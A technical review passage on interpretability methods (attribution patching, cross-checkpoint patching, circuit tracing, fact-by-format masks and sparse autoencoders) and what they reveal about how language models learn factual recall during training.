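Patching needs a separate run for every place a researcher wants to test. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward layer, has 5,280 places to test on a five-token prompt. A complete map for 1,000 prompts of this length at 50 checkpoints requires 264 million patched runs.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from gradients. Let *m*(*h*) be the score of the correct answer as a function of the activation *h* at one place, with the rest of the corrupted run unchanged. For a small change in *h*, the score changes almost linearly, so

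*m*(*h*_clean) − *m*(*h*_corrupted) ≈ (*h*_clean − *h*_corrupted) · ∇*m*(*h*_corrupted)

The left side is the effect of the patch. On the right, the difference is between the activations in the clean and corrupted runs, and the gradient ∇*m* measures how sensitive the score is to each entry of *h*. One backward pass through the corrupted run computes this gradient for every place at once. Lasy and colleagues point out that two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace thousands of patched runs. In the example, the total falls from 264 million runs to 100,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes, which makes it feasible to examine dozens of checkpoints instead of only the last.

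The estimate fails when the change is large and the score is far from linear. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is a single activation that equals −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. Patching *x* raises the probability by 0.995. But the slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03.

A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Lasy and colleagues used five. In this example, five evenly spaced points ending at the clean value give an estimate of 0.98. Averaging requires more passes through the model, but the number still doesn't depend on how many places the researcher tests.

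Such errors could also create false trends. As a model becomes more certain of its answers during training, more of them fall on the flat parts of the curve, and the estimated effects may shrink even if real patches have as much effect as before. A sensible compromise is to use attribution patching to find promising components at every checkpoint, then confirm the most important ones with real patches.

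### Patching only part of a state

A vector with thousands of entries carries much more than one fact, so researchers sometimes patch only a subspace, meaning the part of the vector that lies along one or a few chosen directions. Patching a subspace can change the model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a model's internal state has two entries. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but the later layers would answer "Paris" if it were 1. France's state is then (1, 0) and Italy's is (−1, 0). A researcher chooses the diagonal direction, along which both entries increase equally, and replaces Italy's component in that direction with France's. Italy's state becomes (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch worked only because it gave the second entry a value that it never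 has in a normal run, even though the result seems to show that the model stores capitals along the diagonal.

Patching the whole vector reveals the mistake, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and the answer doesn't change. A result is therefore suspicious if patching part of a state changes the answer much more than patching all of it. The risk of this mistake is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect, because such a search favors directions like the diagonal.

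### Patching between checkpoints

The experiments described so far copy activations within one checkpoint. Copying them between checkpoints could help distinguish whether a model hasn't stored a fact or can't retrieve it. Suppose a model can't name a certain athlete's sport at step 20,000 but can at step 100,000. If the early checkpoint answers correctly when given the late checkpoint's vector for the athlete's name, its upper layers could already extract a sport, but its lower layers had failed to supply one. Copying the early vector into the late checkpoint tests whether that vector already contained the sport in a form the later model can use.

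A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the two checkpoints may represent the same information with different directions in the residual stream. The training loss doesn't determine which direction represents baseball. If we rotated every residual stream vector and adjusted all the weights that read from or write to the stream, the model would make the same predictions (ignoring some complications with normalisation), but its vectors wouldn't work in the original model. Checkpoints from one training run should differ less than this, since each develops from the one before, but their directions can still change, which is why Ravulapalli and Chadha had to refit their probes.

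A transfer can also appear successful when it isn't, because a vector from another checkpoint may disturb the model regardless of what the vector encodes, so the researcher needs a same-input control. Suppose the early checkpoint processes a prompt about a basketball player. The researcher inserts the late checkpoint's vector for a baseball player and measures how much the log-probability of "baseball" rises relative to "basketball". The control is to insert the late checkpoint's vector for the original basketball player instead. If the first patch shifts the balance towards baseball by 2 nats and the control shifts it by 1.5, only 0.5 nats can be due to the change of athlete.

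In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used this control with two checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after the later reinforcement learning. The study illustrates the method but is not evidence about stored facts, because it concerns addition, in which a model works out the answer from the prompt. Dalton paired problems that differed in whether a column received a carry from the column to its right. Exchanging the carry should change only one digit of the answer.

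Probes decoded the incoming carry about equally well at both checkpoints. At the end of the prompt, they were 71% accurate after fine-tuning and 74% accurate after reinforcement learning, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But patching did not give control over the carry. Dalton tried different layers and lengths of text on 16 problems, chose to patch the eight tokens just before the relevant column at layer 27, and tested this choice on 64 new problems. Even within a single checkpoint, the average effect on the target digit was slightly negative, and the patch never produced the complete answer the new carry should have given.

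Results were more encouraging on a smaller set of 15 problem pairs taken from the models' naturally written solutions. The table shows how far, in nats, the patch shifted the model towards the digit expected from the exchanged carry, after subtracting the same-input control.

| Source of the activations | Patched into the fine-tuned checkpoint | Patched into the reinforcement-learning checkpoint |
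|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | 0.21 | 0.27 |

If the two checkpoints represented carries differently, each should respond best to its own activations. Dalton found no sign of this, and the activations from the fine-tuned checkpoint had the larger effect in both checkpoints. The effects on the complete answer were much smaller, and Dalton treats these results as exploratory because the controlled test had failed. With so few problems, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. An algorithm that searched for a carry subspace did little better than the patches. It selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and exchanging that part of the state produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases after fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than any of these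 interventions changed.

Another measurement in the study suggests that compatibility between checkpoints can vary from one token to the next. Dalton took a linear map that other researchers had fitted on the base model to convert middle-layer vectors into the form of final ones, and applied it to vectors from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Just before a carry value, the correct next token had a median rank of 2 when the converted vector was decoded with the base model's output layer, but 49,591 with the checkpoint's own. A few tokens later, just before the result of the same addition, the median ranks were 1 and 2. Dalton tested only 30 carry statements, chosen for their importance to the model's later text, but the difference between the two positions shows that a study that patches between checkpoints needs the control at every position it tests.

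## Recall circuits followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

A patch tests one internal state at one checkpoint. To find out how recall develops, researchers can look for a whole circuit at many checkpoints and check whether the same components still produce the answer.

### Circuits for simple tasks in Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits across checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, over all 300 billion tokens of training. None of its four tasks tests factual recall. In the best-known task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the others, it has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, make a verb agree with its subject, or choose the pronoun that fits a name.

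At each checkpoint, the researchers used a form of attribution patching to estimate how important each connection between components was. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a prompt with a different answer.

In the circuit for the task with John and Mary, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and a second group passes this information to the end of the prompt. There, "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

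The heads that copied names changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance did not fall.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had also changed by measuring how much each step depended on the expected type of head. They divided the effect of disabling those heads by the effect of disabling every head that could influence the same step. From the time the circuit formed until the end of training, the result was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Because they identified the relevant heads anew at each checkpoint, the test measures whether heads of the right type performed each step, even if the individual heads changed. It couldn't detect a different algorithm that came earlier, however, because they worked out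 the algorithm from a finished model and tested only checkpoints where all the head types were present.

It is unclear how far this applies to factual recall, where a model must retrieve the answer from its weights rather than copy a name like "Mary" from the prompt. The pronoun task comes closest, because the model must have learned from its training text that Paul is usually a man's name. In that task, the circuit's components sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show different trends.

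### Tracing contributions with information flow routes

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed real facts through the pretraining of OLMo-7B. They judged that activation patching would take too much compute for 40 checkpoints of a model this size, so they used information flow routes, which need only one forward pass per text.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed the method. It scores the terms that add up to each vector in the residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

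1. Run the text through the model and save the activations.
2. Start with the final vector at the position where the model predicts the next token.
3. Score each term in the sum that produced this vector by how close the term is to the whole sum.
4. Keep the terms whose share of the total score is above a cutoff, such as 4%.
5. Go to the vectors from which those terms came, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the route reaches the input.

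For a term *z* in a sum *y*, the score is

proximity(*z*, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*z* − *y*‖₁, 0)

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the old vector is (5, 2), head A adds (3, 1) and head B adds (0, −1). The sum is (8, 2), and its length by this measure is 10. The old vector is at a distance of 3 from the sum and scores 7. Head A is at a distance of 6 and scores 4. Head B is at a distance of 11, so its score is 0. The old vector therefore gets 64% of the importance, head A 36% and head B nothing.

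Yet without head B, the second entry would be 3 instead of 2, and if later layers depend on that entry, removing the head could change the answer. Conversely, a head may add a large vector without affecting which token the model predicts. The method measures how much each component adds to a vector, without intervening to test whether the answer depends on that addition. It also starts from the model's final vector even when the prediction is wrong, so at an early checkpoint some of the routes lead to wrong answers.

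There is evidence that the routes contain the right components, along with others. In the task with John and Mary, Ferrando and Voita recovered the heads that earlier patching studies had found in GPT-2. This took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. But several other heads were on the route for almost every prompt, and dropped out only when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for contrasting prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024) applied both information flow routes and path patching, which tests connections by intervening on them, to multilingual models. It also notes that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

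Because the method never removes a head, backup heads can't distort comparisons between checkpoints, as they can when components are removed. However, Hakimi and colleagues point out that it doesn't work on Pythia models, whose attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel, so they couldn't compare their results with that family.

### Ten relations in OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues used checkpoints taken every 5,000 steps from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion. Their 160 facts came from ten relations. They call seven of these location-based, including capitals and company headquarters but also official languages and athletes' sports. In the other three, the answer is the name of a book's author, a film's director or a company's chief executive.

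The analysis includes only facts for which the final model gave the first token of the answer a probability above 75%, so accuracy has to reach 100% by the end. The curves show when the model learned facts that it recalled well by the end of training, and they leave out any facts that it learned and later lost.

Accuracy first reached 80% at the fifth checkpoint for location-based relations, after 104 billion tokens, and at the fourteenth for names, after 293 billion. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which gives the model more candidates to choose from. Frequency could also explain the gap. In their count of a large text corpus, the subjects and answers of the location-based facts appeared about 92,000 times each on average, compared with 2,000 times for the name facts, and Merullo and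 colleagues' results suggest that the more frequent facts would come first. Guessing may have helped too, as the 12 athletes in the dataset play only four sports between them.

To see how the circuit changed, Hakimi and colleagues gave each attention head a role based on how often it was on the route:

- A general head is on the route for more than 10% of all tokens in the test sentences.
- An entity head exceeds 10% only on the tokens of subjects and answers.
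- A relation-answer head exceeds 10% only on the answers of a particular relation.
- An answer-specific head exceeds 10% only on the answer to a particular fact.

All other heads count as inactive. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model relies on general heads first and develops specialised ones later. The two specialised groups grew from 17% of active heads to 42%, although general heads remained the largest group and gained the most members.

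Hakimi and colleagues' study probably starts too late to show how recall first develops. Its first checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when OLMo already had the correct official language among its ten most likely tokens for every country tested. In Pythia, name-mover heads formed much earlier, after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Answer-specific heads changed the most. Hakimi and colleagues measured the overlap between a checkpoint and the final model by dividing the number of heads that were answer-specific in both by the number that were answer-specific in either. Even for the last intermediate checkpoint, the overlap was only 0.2. Two sets of 99 heads have an overlap of 0.2 if they share 33, while two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.05.

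Nearly 70% of the training run lies between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model, so this may not be the constant reorganisation it looks like. The definition of the role also makes it unstable. Most answers are shorter than ten tokens, so a head that is on the route for even one of them exceeds 10%. If its importance is close to the method's cutoff, a tiny change in the model can move it in or out of the group. A general head's role, by contrast, depends on an average over all the sentences.

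Between the twentieth and fortieth checkpoints, heads moved between the inactive and answer-specific groups more than 800 times, almost equally often in each direction. This pattern is consistent with noise, but real changes of function could also produce it. One could distinguish the two by tracing the same facts in two different wordings at a single checkpoint. If the two sets of answer-specific heads also overlapped by about 0.2, most of the apparent turnover would be noise.

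### Different thresholds for heads and feed-forward layers

Hakimi and colleagues also report that feed-forward layers are more stable than attention heads. Most of the 32 layers had a general role throughout training, though many of them shifted to the relation-answer role around the seventh and eighth checkpoints, as accuracy passed 80%. Layers that took on specialised roles usually returned to the general one. Roles hardly changed from the middle of the network upwards.

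But they used different thresholds for the two kinds of component. A head had to be on the route for more than 10% of the relevant tokens, and a feed-forward layer for more than 90%. A head that goes from 8% to 12% changes its role, while a feed-forward layer that goes from 92% to 100% keeps it. The same amount of change can therefore count as turnover for a head and as stability for a feed-forward layer.

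Using the same threshold would not make the comparison fair, because the components differ so much in size. Ferrando and Voita explain that feed-forward layers generally get higher importance scores because the method divides the attention output among many heads but treats each feed-forward layer as one unit. With a threshold of 10%, nearly all 32 layers might count as general at every checkpoint, which would make high overlap almost certain. If 28 of the 32 layers are general at one checkpoint and 28 at another, the two groups must share at least 24, so the overlap is at least 0.75 even if the layers are chosen at random.

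Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that the high threshold may exaggerate how general the feed-forward layers are, and that larger units are more likely to look general. They found the same overall trends when they tried other thresholds for the heads within a range they consider reasonable, but this doesn't address the comparison between heads and feed-forward layers.

A feed-forward layer could also remain on every route while training overwrites some of the facts it stores, because it contains thousands of neurons and different neurons may be responsible for different facts. The stable roles in OLMo are therefore compatible with Zucchet and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting happens mainly in the feed-forward layers. To compare feed-forward layers with attention heads properly, researchers would have to trace individual neurons or groups of neurons about as large as a head. Hakimi and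 colleagues lacked the computing resources to trace neurons.

### One fact in six question formats

Both studies tested each task or fact in essentially one form. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model that learns a fact in one question format can also use it in others. If all formats draw on one stored copy of the fact, the model should be able to use the fact in each format as soon as it can handle that format.

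Suppose a model can answer the open question about France's capital from checkpoint 30 and becomes competent at multiple-choice questions in general at checkpoint 40. It should be able to pick Paris from a list of options by checkpoint 40. If it can't do so until checkpoint 55, or never does, that counts as a violation. The deadline for any fact and format is the checkpoint where the fact first became available in another format or the checkpoint where the model became competent in the tested format, whichever is later.

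Elhelo and colleagues tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. The facts covered capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. For each relation and format, they wrote ten versions of the prompt.

They rescaled the probability of the correct answer so that 0 was chance and 1 was certainty. A fact counted as known in a format when its average rescaled probability was above 0.6, which is a probability of 70% when there are four options. A model counted as competent in a format once it knew at least 25% of the facts in that format. The last column of the table gives the share of facts that met the deadline.

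| Format | Task for the model | Competent from | Facts on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word in the same sentence | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Name the capital of France | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Pick the capital from four cities | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
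| Negative multiple choice | Pick the city that is not the capital from two | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | Judge a statement about the capital | End of the long-context stage | 65.3% |

The 230 facts and six formats gave 1,380 pairs. Elhelo and colleagues excluded 349, half of them because the fact had appeared first in the format being tested. They excluded others because the fact was late and, at its deadline, the model no longer knew it in any other format or was no longer competent in the format being tested. This second rule favored the idea of a shared copy, because it removed only pairs that would otherwise have counted as violations. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9% were violations.

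Violations made up 50.9% of pairs when the cutoff for knowing a fact was lowered from 0.6 to 0.4, and 49.2% when it was raised to 0.8. The result depended more on the cutoff in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 model, where violations made up 50.3% of pairs at 0.6, 44.7% at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8. Only about two-thirds as many pairs could be tested at 0.8.

The results leave little doubt that the point in training at which a model learns a fact depends on how researchers ask for it. It is less clear whether the model has several copies of the fact, because some question formats require less knowledge than others. A model that has learned only that Bhutan's capital is in Asia can do better than chance on a multiple-choice question but can't name Thimphu. A single copy that strengthens gradually could therefore be enough to answer in one format long before it is enough in another.

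The direction of the violations partly supports this. Of the facts the model first knew in a format that offers an answer to choose or judge, only 3% to 42% were on time in other formats, excluding true-or-false questions as a target. For facts it first knew in a format where it had to produce the answer, the figure was 40% to 90%. But different demands can't explain every violation, since a model that can name a capital should also be able to recognise it.

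Some of the remaining violations may come from defining competence in a format as answering 25% of the facts correctly. A model that has just reached this threshold may still be learning how to handle the format, yet the test counts a violation for any fact that it misses there but already answers correctly in another format. This probably matters most for negative multiple choice, which the model mastered so late that it must already have been answering many of the facts correctly in other formats.

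Elhelo and colleagues also tested statistically whether the model uses one copy of each fact across formats. They argue that, if it did, the log-probability of a correct answer should be the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. The data departed from this pattern at every checkpoint, and the share of variance due to the combination of fact and format grew from 4% at the first checkpoint to 23% in the final model.

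A single copy could produce this result too, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose a model gives the capital of France a probability of 0.99 in both open and multiple-choice questions, but gives the capital of Bhutan 0.2 in open questions and 0.8 in multiple choice. Switching from open questions to multiple choice then raises the log probability by 1.4 nats for Bhutan and leaves it unchanged for France, although the model may store both facts in the same way and differ only in how strongly it stores them.

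### Masks for a fact and a format

Elhelo and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by searching for components that it needs for one fact in one format. They searched four finished chat models, OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion, so the experiment doesn't follow components through training.

For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, a list that marks every attention head and feed-forward neuron as selected or not. The model's weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the mask. It tried to satisfy three conditions while selecting as few components as possible:

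- Necessity: setting the selected components to zero should reduce the probability of the correct answer to chance.
- Sufficiency: when placeholder characters replace "France" in the prompt, copying in the selected components' activations from the original run should bring the answer back.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

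The masks for each fact were trained one after another, and no mask could reuse components from an earlier one. The masks were then tested on new wordings and on facts not used to train the specificity condition. The tests also included two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where a certain landmark stands, in place of sentence completion, which doesn't suit chat models.

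For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the selected components reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and other formats changed by at most 8%. In the sufficiency test, the selected components restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy that the placeholder had removed. (Above 100%, the patched model did slightly better than the original.) Switching off the selected components in Gemma 2 27B had similar effects, with drops of 10% to 93% on the target and changes of at most 2% elsewhere.

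The masks were still almost separate when Elhelo and colleagues allowed them to share components. The average overlap between two formats for the same fact was 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004, so the neuron overlap was small but above chance.

Formats in which the model chooses or judges an answer were harder to isolate than those in which it produces one. Elhelo and colleagues measured this with an entanglement score, which averages the damage to other facts, the damage to other formats, and the share of the target's accuracy that survived. The mean score was 0.21 for choosing and judging and 0.11 for producing. They interpret a high score as a sign that formats share components, but it can also mean that the mask failed to disable its target, and negative multiple-choice questions did typically show the smallest drops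 in accuracy.

They then examined chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If each format has its own components, reasoning might help by using those of several formats. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, switching off the components for the format being tested lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% without reasoning, but by only 12% to 30% with it. Switching off the components for another format lowered accuracy less without reasoning (by at most 8%) than with it (by 11% to 31%).

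This fits their explanation. A model that writes "the landmark is in Egypt" while reasoning about a multiple-choice question has turned it into something like a completion task, and would need the components for completing sentences. However, Elhelo and colleagues picked the most damaging other format separately for each fact and condition, so both drops are larger than an average would be. Reasoning also generates up to 200 tokens, so damage to any component has more chances to cause an error. Switching off the same number of random components would show how much of the drop comes from the longer output.

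### Separate storage or separate access

Elhelo and colleagues argue that separate masks mean the model stores France's capital several times, rather than storing it once and having different ways of getting to it. Switching off a shared copy should have removed the fact in every format, and switching off the machinery for reading facts in one format should have impaired every fact in that format. Neither happened.

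A mask can appear specific to one fact in one format even when no part of the model is, because it can remove a little of the fact's shared copy and a little of the format's machinery. Suppose the model answers correctly when a score is above 3. The stored copy of a country's capital, which all formats share, contributes 2 points, and the machinery for a format, which all countries share, contributes another 2. If a mask removes 0.6 points from France's copy and 0.6 from the machinery for open questions, the score for the open question about France drops from 4 to 2.8, and the model gets it wrong. The scores for the multiple-choice question about France and the open question about Germany drop only to 3.4, so the model still answers both correctly.

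The sufficiency test would catch this case, because restoring 0.6 of France's 2 points would not bring back the answer, but it would miss a group of late-layer neurons that write "Paris" into the final vector when the prompt is an open question. The model would need these neurons to answer the open question about France, and copying their activations would restore the answer. They would have no role in multiple choice, where the answer is an option number. They could therefore meet all three conditions even if the link from France to Paris were stored once, in earlier layers.

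Elhelo and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that machinery specific to both a fact and a format already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion. The neurons in this example encode only the answer, though. They would be just as useful for saying which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A direct test would be to switch off the components for France's capital and ask that question in the same format. On the other hand, such neurons can't easily explain why the masks for open questions and for filling in blanks were also largely separate, since both require the word "Paris". (There was an exception in Gemma 2 27B, where the components for filling in the blank restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.)

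The search also favours separate masks, even when masks are allowed to overlap. The specificity condition penalises any component that several formats need, which steers the search away from a shared copy of the fact. The experiment gives good evidence that some components matter much more for one format than for others, but it can't show how much of the fact's storage the formats share.

Another possibility is that a model has several interchangeable sets of components for the same fact in the same format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest checking this by excluding the components of one mask and searching again for the same fact and format. If the second search also succeeded, finding different components for two formats would be less remarkable. The facts they used may be especially likely to have such spare sets, because the study included only facts that the model already answered well in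 every format.

Researchers have not yet combined the masks with checkpoints, though doing so would be more informative about learning. A researcher could choose a checkpoint at which the model answers the open question about a fact but is not yet competent in multiple choice, and find the components that the open question needs. They could then switch off the same components at a later checkpoint, when the model gets both formats right. If the model then failed the multiple-choice question too, the new format would be relying on components the model already used for the fact. If it failed only the open question, it would have developed another way to reach the answer. This experiment would require a mask trained without the penalty for affecting other formats. It would also require a check that the old components still have the same function, since Tigges and colleagues found that individual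 heads can lose their function while the model's behaviour stays the same.

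## Sparse autoencoders trained separately at each checkpoint

Attention heads and feed-forward layers are coarse units for following what a model learns, because each usually handles many unrelated things. Probes are finer, but a researcher has to choose the property in advance and supply labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks activations into features without labels, so it could reveal what a checkpoint represents even if nobody thought to look for it.

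### Superposition and the sparse code

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more properties than its vectors have entries. Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 entries but can represent far more than 768 properties if their directions can overlap slightly, as in the associative memories that Nichani and colleagues analysed. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few properties are present at once, as in a sentence about French cathedrals, which doesn't need the directions for baseball or tax law.

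If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector *x* is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE tries to recover both the list, known as a dictionary, and the weights:

1. The encoder computes a score for every feature: *s* = *W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc.
2. The top-k rule keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. The result, *z*, is the sparse code.
3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its value in the code and adds up the results: *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.
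4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction.

Some SAEs set negative scores to zero and add a loss term that penalizes the sum of the remaining values, instead of using a top-k rule. This also makes most of the code zero.

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, there are no biases, and *k* is 1. For *x* = (3, 4.5), the scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. The SAE keeps only the third feature and reconstructs 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), with a loss of 0.09. Keeping the second feature instead would give (0, 4.5), with a loss of 9.

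To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, gave a language model ten such texts and asked for a label. They then asked the language model which of ten new texts the label fitted, five of which activated the feature. They kept only features that scored above 0.9 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, which with ten texts allows at most one false alarm and no misses. One feature that passed was labelled "Newton's Laws Applications".

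Such a label describes what activates a feature, but not what the model uses it for. To test the feature's use by ablation, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set the feature to zero, and measure how much the loss rises. The baseline has to be the loss with the full reconstruction, because the reconstruction is imperfect and raises the loss by itself.

### Matching features between checkpoints

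The order of an SAE's features doesn't affect its reconstructions, so feature 12 in one checkpoint's SAE has no special connection to feature 12 in an SAE trained separately at the next checkpoint. Before researchers can say that a feature persisted, they have to decide which feature in the later SAE, if any, is the same one.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained an SAE for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the residual stream has entries, which makes 49,152 in the smaller model, and *k* is 32. They compared consecutive checkpoints as follows:

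1. Run both checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and record every feature's activation on each token.
2. Count a feature as alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of the tokens.
3. Calculate the correlation *r* between the activations of each earlier feature and each later one.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
5. Accept a pair if *r* is at least 0.5. A live feature without a partner at the earlier checkpoint counts as born, and one without a partner at the later checkpoint counts as dead.

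Suppose feature A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with later features 1 and 2, while feature B has correlations of 0.85 and 0.1. The algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1, because those correlations add up to 1.65, while the alternative pairing totals only 1.0. Without B, it would pair A with 1 and count feature 2 as born, even though feature 2 responds to mostly the same text as A. A birth can therefore mean that a later dictionary has split one feature into two. The cut-off of 0.5 is also lenient, because features with that correlation share only a quarter of their variance.

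Counting only live features excludes most facts. Hardly any name makes up 0.5% of ordinary text, so a feature for France or LeBron James would not count. At step 1,000, the four dictionaries for Pythia-160M had a combined 3,198 live features, less than 2% of all their features.

### Births, deaths and survival

Stecher and colleagues count a feature's birth or death once for every token on which the feature is active, so features active on more tokens add more to the counts. The table gives these counts in thousands, summed over the four layers.

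| Training steps | Births, 160M | Deaths, 160M | Births, 410M | Deaths, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288 | 225 | 1,414 | 306 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154 | 77 | 287 | 115 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 91 | 366 | 82 | 136 |

From the first period to the second, births per training step fell 75-fold in the smaller model and 44-fold in the larger one. Part of this fall comes from the spacing of the checkpoints, because the second interval is nine times as long as the first. If the model replaced all its features between any two checkpoints, each interval would have about the same number of births, and the rate per step would fall ninefold. The observed fall is much larger, so features seem to change faster early in training.

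Most of the late deaths in Pythia-160M come from its last layer, where the number of live features dropped from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The model itself changed, since measurements that don't involve an SAE showed that the largest activations in that layer shrank sevenfold and that the vectors came to vary along far fewer directions. Training an SAE on ten times as much data at the final checkpoint raised the number of live features only from 37 to 38. The model's loss on held-out text kept falling during the drop, so its overall performance gave no sign of the change.

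The features that survived were mostly broad. Stecher and colleagues divided the features alive at step 1,000 into quarters by how widely their activity was spread over the tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter could be followed to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. But the method is biased towards this result, because a narrow feature close to the 0.5% threshold needs to lose only a few tokens to count as dead.

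About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Switching them all off in Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Switching off a similar number of similarly broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 nats, though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 nats without the persistent features and 0.14 nats without the less persistent ones.

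These persistent features don't seem to represent knowledge. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 either had no clear meaning or responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese text. Switching off these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while switching off the other 32, which had clearer labels, raised it by only 0.001 nats.

Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starts and with SAEs trained on more data. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across the random starts, and the gap in ablation effects in Pythia-410M appeared every time. This supports the overall pattern, but different features may have persisted in each run. The original SAEs were also trained very briefly, each on at most 256,000 activation vectors. Even the larger run on the last layer used only 1.28 million, whereas other studies of Pythia have used 100 million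 or more.

### Academic subjects in Pythia-12B

Sawmya and colleagues avoided matching features across checkpoints by training one small SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applying it to 24 earlier ones. They used about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions as texts and represented each by the vector at its last token. The SAE had 512 features and a *k* of 1, so it described each question with a single feature. They selected features whose labels were close in meaning to the names of nine subjects: biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, economics, history, law, philosophy and business.

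Fewer than 3% of the selected features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were by the end. The share rose unevenly, falling by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then rising by 56 points over the next 10,000. Some features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps. No features for history, biology, chemistry or business were active until about step 10,000, but nearly all were active by some point between steps 30,000 and 60,000.

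Sawmya and colleagues interpret this as the gradual accumulation of knowledge, but a model can recognise a chemistry question without knowing the answer. The labels also fit the subjects only loosely. For example, "Comparative Analysis" counts as history, and "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counts as both biology and chemistry. Because the dictionary comes from the final checkpoint, a feature can also seem absent at an earlier checkpoint where the model represents the subject along a different direction. The drop at step 30,000 could be a temporary change of direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha had the same problem when they fitted probes at one checkpoint and used them at others.

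Sawmya and colleagues also trained SAEs on single layers and applied each one to the other layers. Features from the first layers were mostly inactive in the middle layers and partly active again near the output. They suggest that early and late layers may both represent details of specific tokens. But the same direction may represent something different in another layer, so a feature becoming active again doesn't establish that the same information has returned.

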